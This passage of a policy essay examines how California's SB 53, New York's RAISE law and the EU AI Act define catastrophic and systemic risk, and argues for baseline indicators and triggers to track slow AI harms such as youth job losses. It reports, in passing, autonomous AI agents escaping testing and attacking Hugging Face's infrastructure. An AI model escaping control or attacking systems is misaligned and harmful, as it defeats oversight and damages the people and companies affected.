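| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | A significant effect on the EU market from a powerful model's reach or its harm to society; no set number | Yes | Possibly |

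Both states lowered the required number of victims but added or tightened the condition that excludes the slow version. The wider California wording appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York changed its definition to specify harm from a single incident, as California's does. The amended New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

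AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets conditions on what the model did as well as on timing. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If 60 people died after a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves, the law would probably not treat this as a catastrophic risk, even if they all died on the same day.

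SB 53 partly covers the slow version. A developer must report any loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury within 15 days of discovering it. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymous yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, so a reader could in principle notice six deaths every year. But the developer would first have to discover that its agents caused each hospital's failure. The developer's published safety plan has to cover only catastrophic risks, so it could leave out a hazard that kills six people at a time.

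The July 2025 draft would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused financial damage, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators had removed this provision by September, and an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes such changes to concerns raised by the bill's opponents.

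Reasonable arguments support the single-incident rule. A company can plan for an attack on a power grid, but it would struggle to forecast every small harm its model might contribute to over ten years. Courts would also have to decide which small harms to add together. A law about catastrophes need not cover slow harm if other laws do, but few of them do so for AI.

On paper, the European definitions are better suited to slow harm. "Systemic risk" includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, and these effects don't have to happen at once. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to consider harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the definitions are vague, so they are harder to apply than a numerical threshold. Two honest companies could disagree about whether their chatbots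 were damaging society, and each company makes the first assessment of its own models.

### What an incident register can record

To add up small harms, a regulator would need a list of them. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its entries from news articles and uses AI to summarise and label them. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* classifies the July attack as an incident because an AI agent directly harmed a company's property. It lists the harm as economic and reputational.

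A later entry, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, combines escapes by models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic with Alabama's investigation. The attack on Hugging Face now appears in two entries, and one of them covers several escapes. Anyone who uses the number of entries to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous will partly be measuring how journalists and software group the news.

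The monitor would record the afternoon hospital disaster within days. It would record the ten-year version only when a reporter noticed that AI was behind a particular failure, and most of the 60 deaths might never appear. The OECD's formal definition of an AI incident is wider, since it includes a "circumstance or series of events", but a monitor that relies on news articles can record a circumstance only after someone has written about it. The twelve graduates the insurance office never hired could not appear at all, because newspapers don't report jobs that were never advertised.

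Official reporting forms have a similar bias. California and New York both ask for the date of a critical safety incident, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes in New York's case. Nobody could give the date on which a society began to lose its ability to judge evidence, though the question is sensible for a break-in. A register could include such gradual harms by accepting studies as well as events, so that a measured fall in hiring or trust had its own entry, updated each year.

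### Making slow harm visible

The most urgent need is for baseline measurements, taken before a harm has had much time to develop. Researchers could detect the employment gap among young Americans partly because their payroll data began in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Baby teeth let scientists reconstruct children's exposure to fallout years later, but there is no similar physical record of a society's trust and judgement. If nobody tests in 2027 how well people can check a claim without AI, researchers in 2037 will have no 2027 results to compare with their own.

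Governments would also have to accept the baseline, which is easier if an independent body chooses it. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI to summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already does similar work, with contributors from universities and research institutes in several countries. Its first edition, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that governments acting on limited evidence may take unnecessary or useless measures, while those that wait may be unprepared if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

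Evidence of a slow harm may never become dramatic enough to make governments stop waiting and act. A panel could help by stating each year how far the harm had progressed and how much of it was due to AI, much as scientists did for ozone in 1988. But the panel could not make governments respond. The UN's climate panel has published assessments since 1990, and emission cuts are still too small.

California has begun to collect indicators of job losses. In May the Governor of California (2026) ordered state agencies to look for early signs of disruption, and in June introduced an online tool for tracking AI-related job losses (Governor of California, 2026). A law signed on 30 September requires employers to say when AI has caused a mass layoff (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Like New York's similar question, the law does not cover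 jobs that employers never advertise.

An indicator is more useful if a law specifies in advance what will happen when it reaches a certain level. Suppose Congress had decided in 2025 to pay for trainee posts once employment of young people in exposed jobs fell 20% behind that of their peers. The shortfall had reached 19% by June 2026, so officials would now be preparing to spend the money. Congress would already have debated the policy, and the change would not have to wait for a disaster to make it politically possible.

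The main objection is that people would manipulate the indicator or set the trigger too late, and both are realistic risks. Controlling for education is defensible and halves one version of the employment gap, so a finance ministry that wanted to save money could adopt that version and never reach the trigger. Employers could reclassify jobs, and AI companies could report one large incident as several small ones. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

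A badly chosen baseline can also end a response while the harm continues. American states extend unemployment benefits automatically when the share of insured workers claiming them is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. If this share rises from 4% to 6% and stays there, it is 150% of the earlier average in the first year. In the second year it is exactly 120%, because the average has risen to 5%. In the third it is 100%, and the extra benefits stop although just as many people are out of work. After the 2008 recession Congress had to let states look back three years instead of two. An AI indicator should therefore use a fixed baseline. A moving one would treat each new level of cyberattacks or job losses as normal, as people tend to do.

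Politicians can also ignore a trigger. Under a 2003 law, Medicare's trustees issue a warning when they expect general taxes to pay for more than 45% of the programme, and the president is supposed to propose a remedy. Congress did not pass the proposal George W. Bush sent it in 2008, and later presidents have mostly disregarded the warnings.

These problems are smaller if an independent agency does the measuring, if the trigger depends on several indicators, and if the first response is cheap. Reaching a low trigger might require only a public hearing, while higher ones could require spending or restrictions. The point of no return for gradual disempowerment is unknown, so a government could set an early trigger. Once AI made most of the decisions in a public service, the ministry in charge would have to keep enough trained staff to run the service by hand. If the danger turned out to be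 exaggerated, the ministry would have paid some staff it didn't need.
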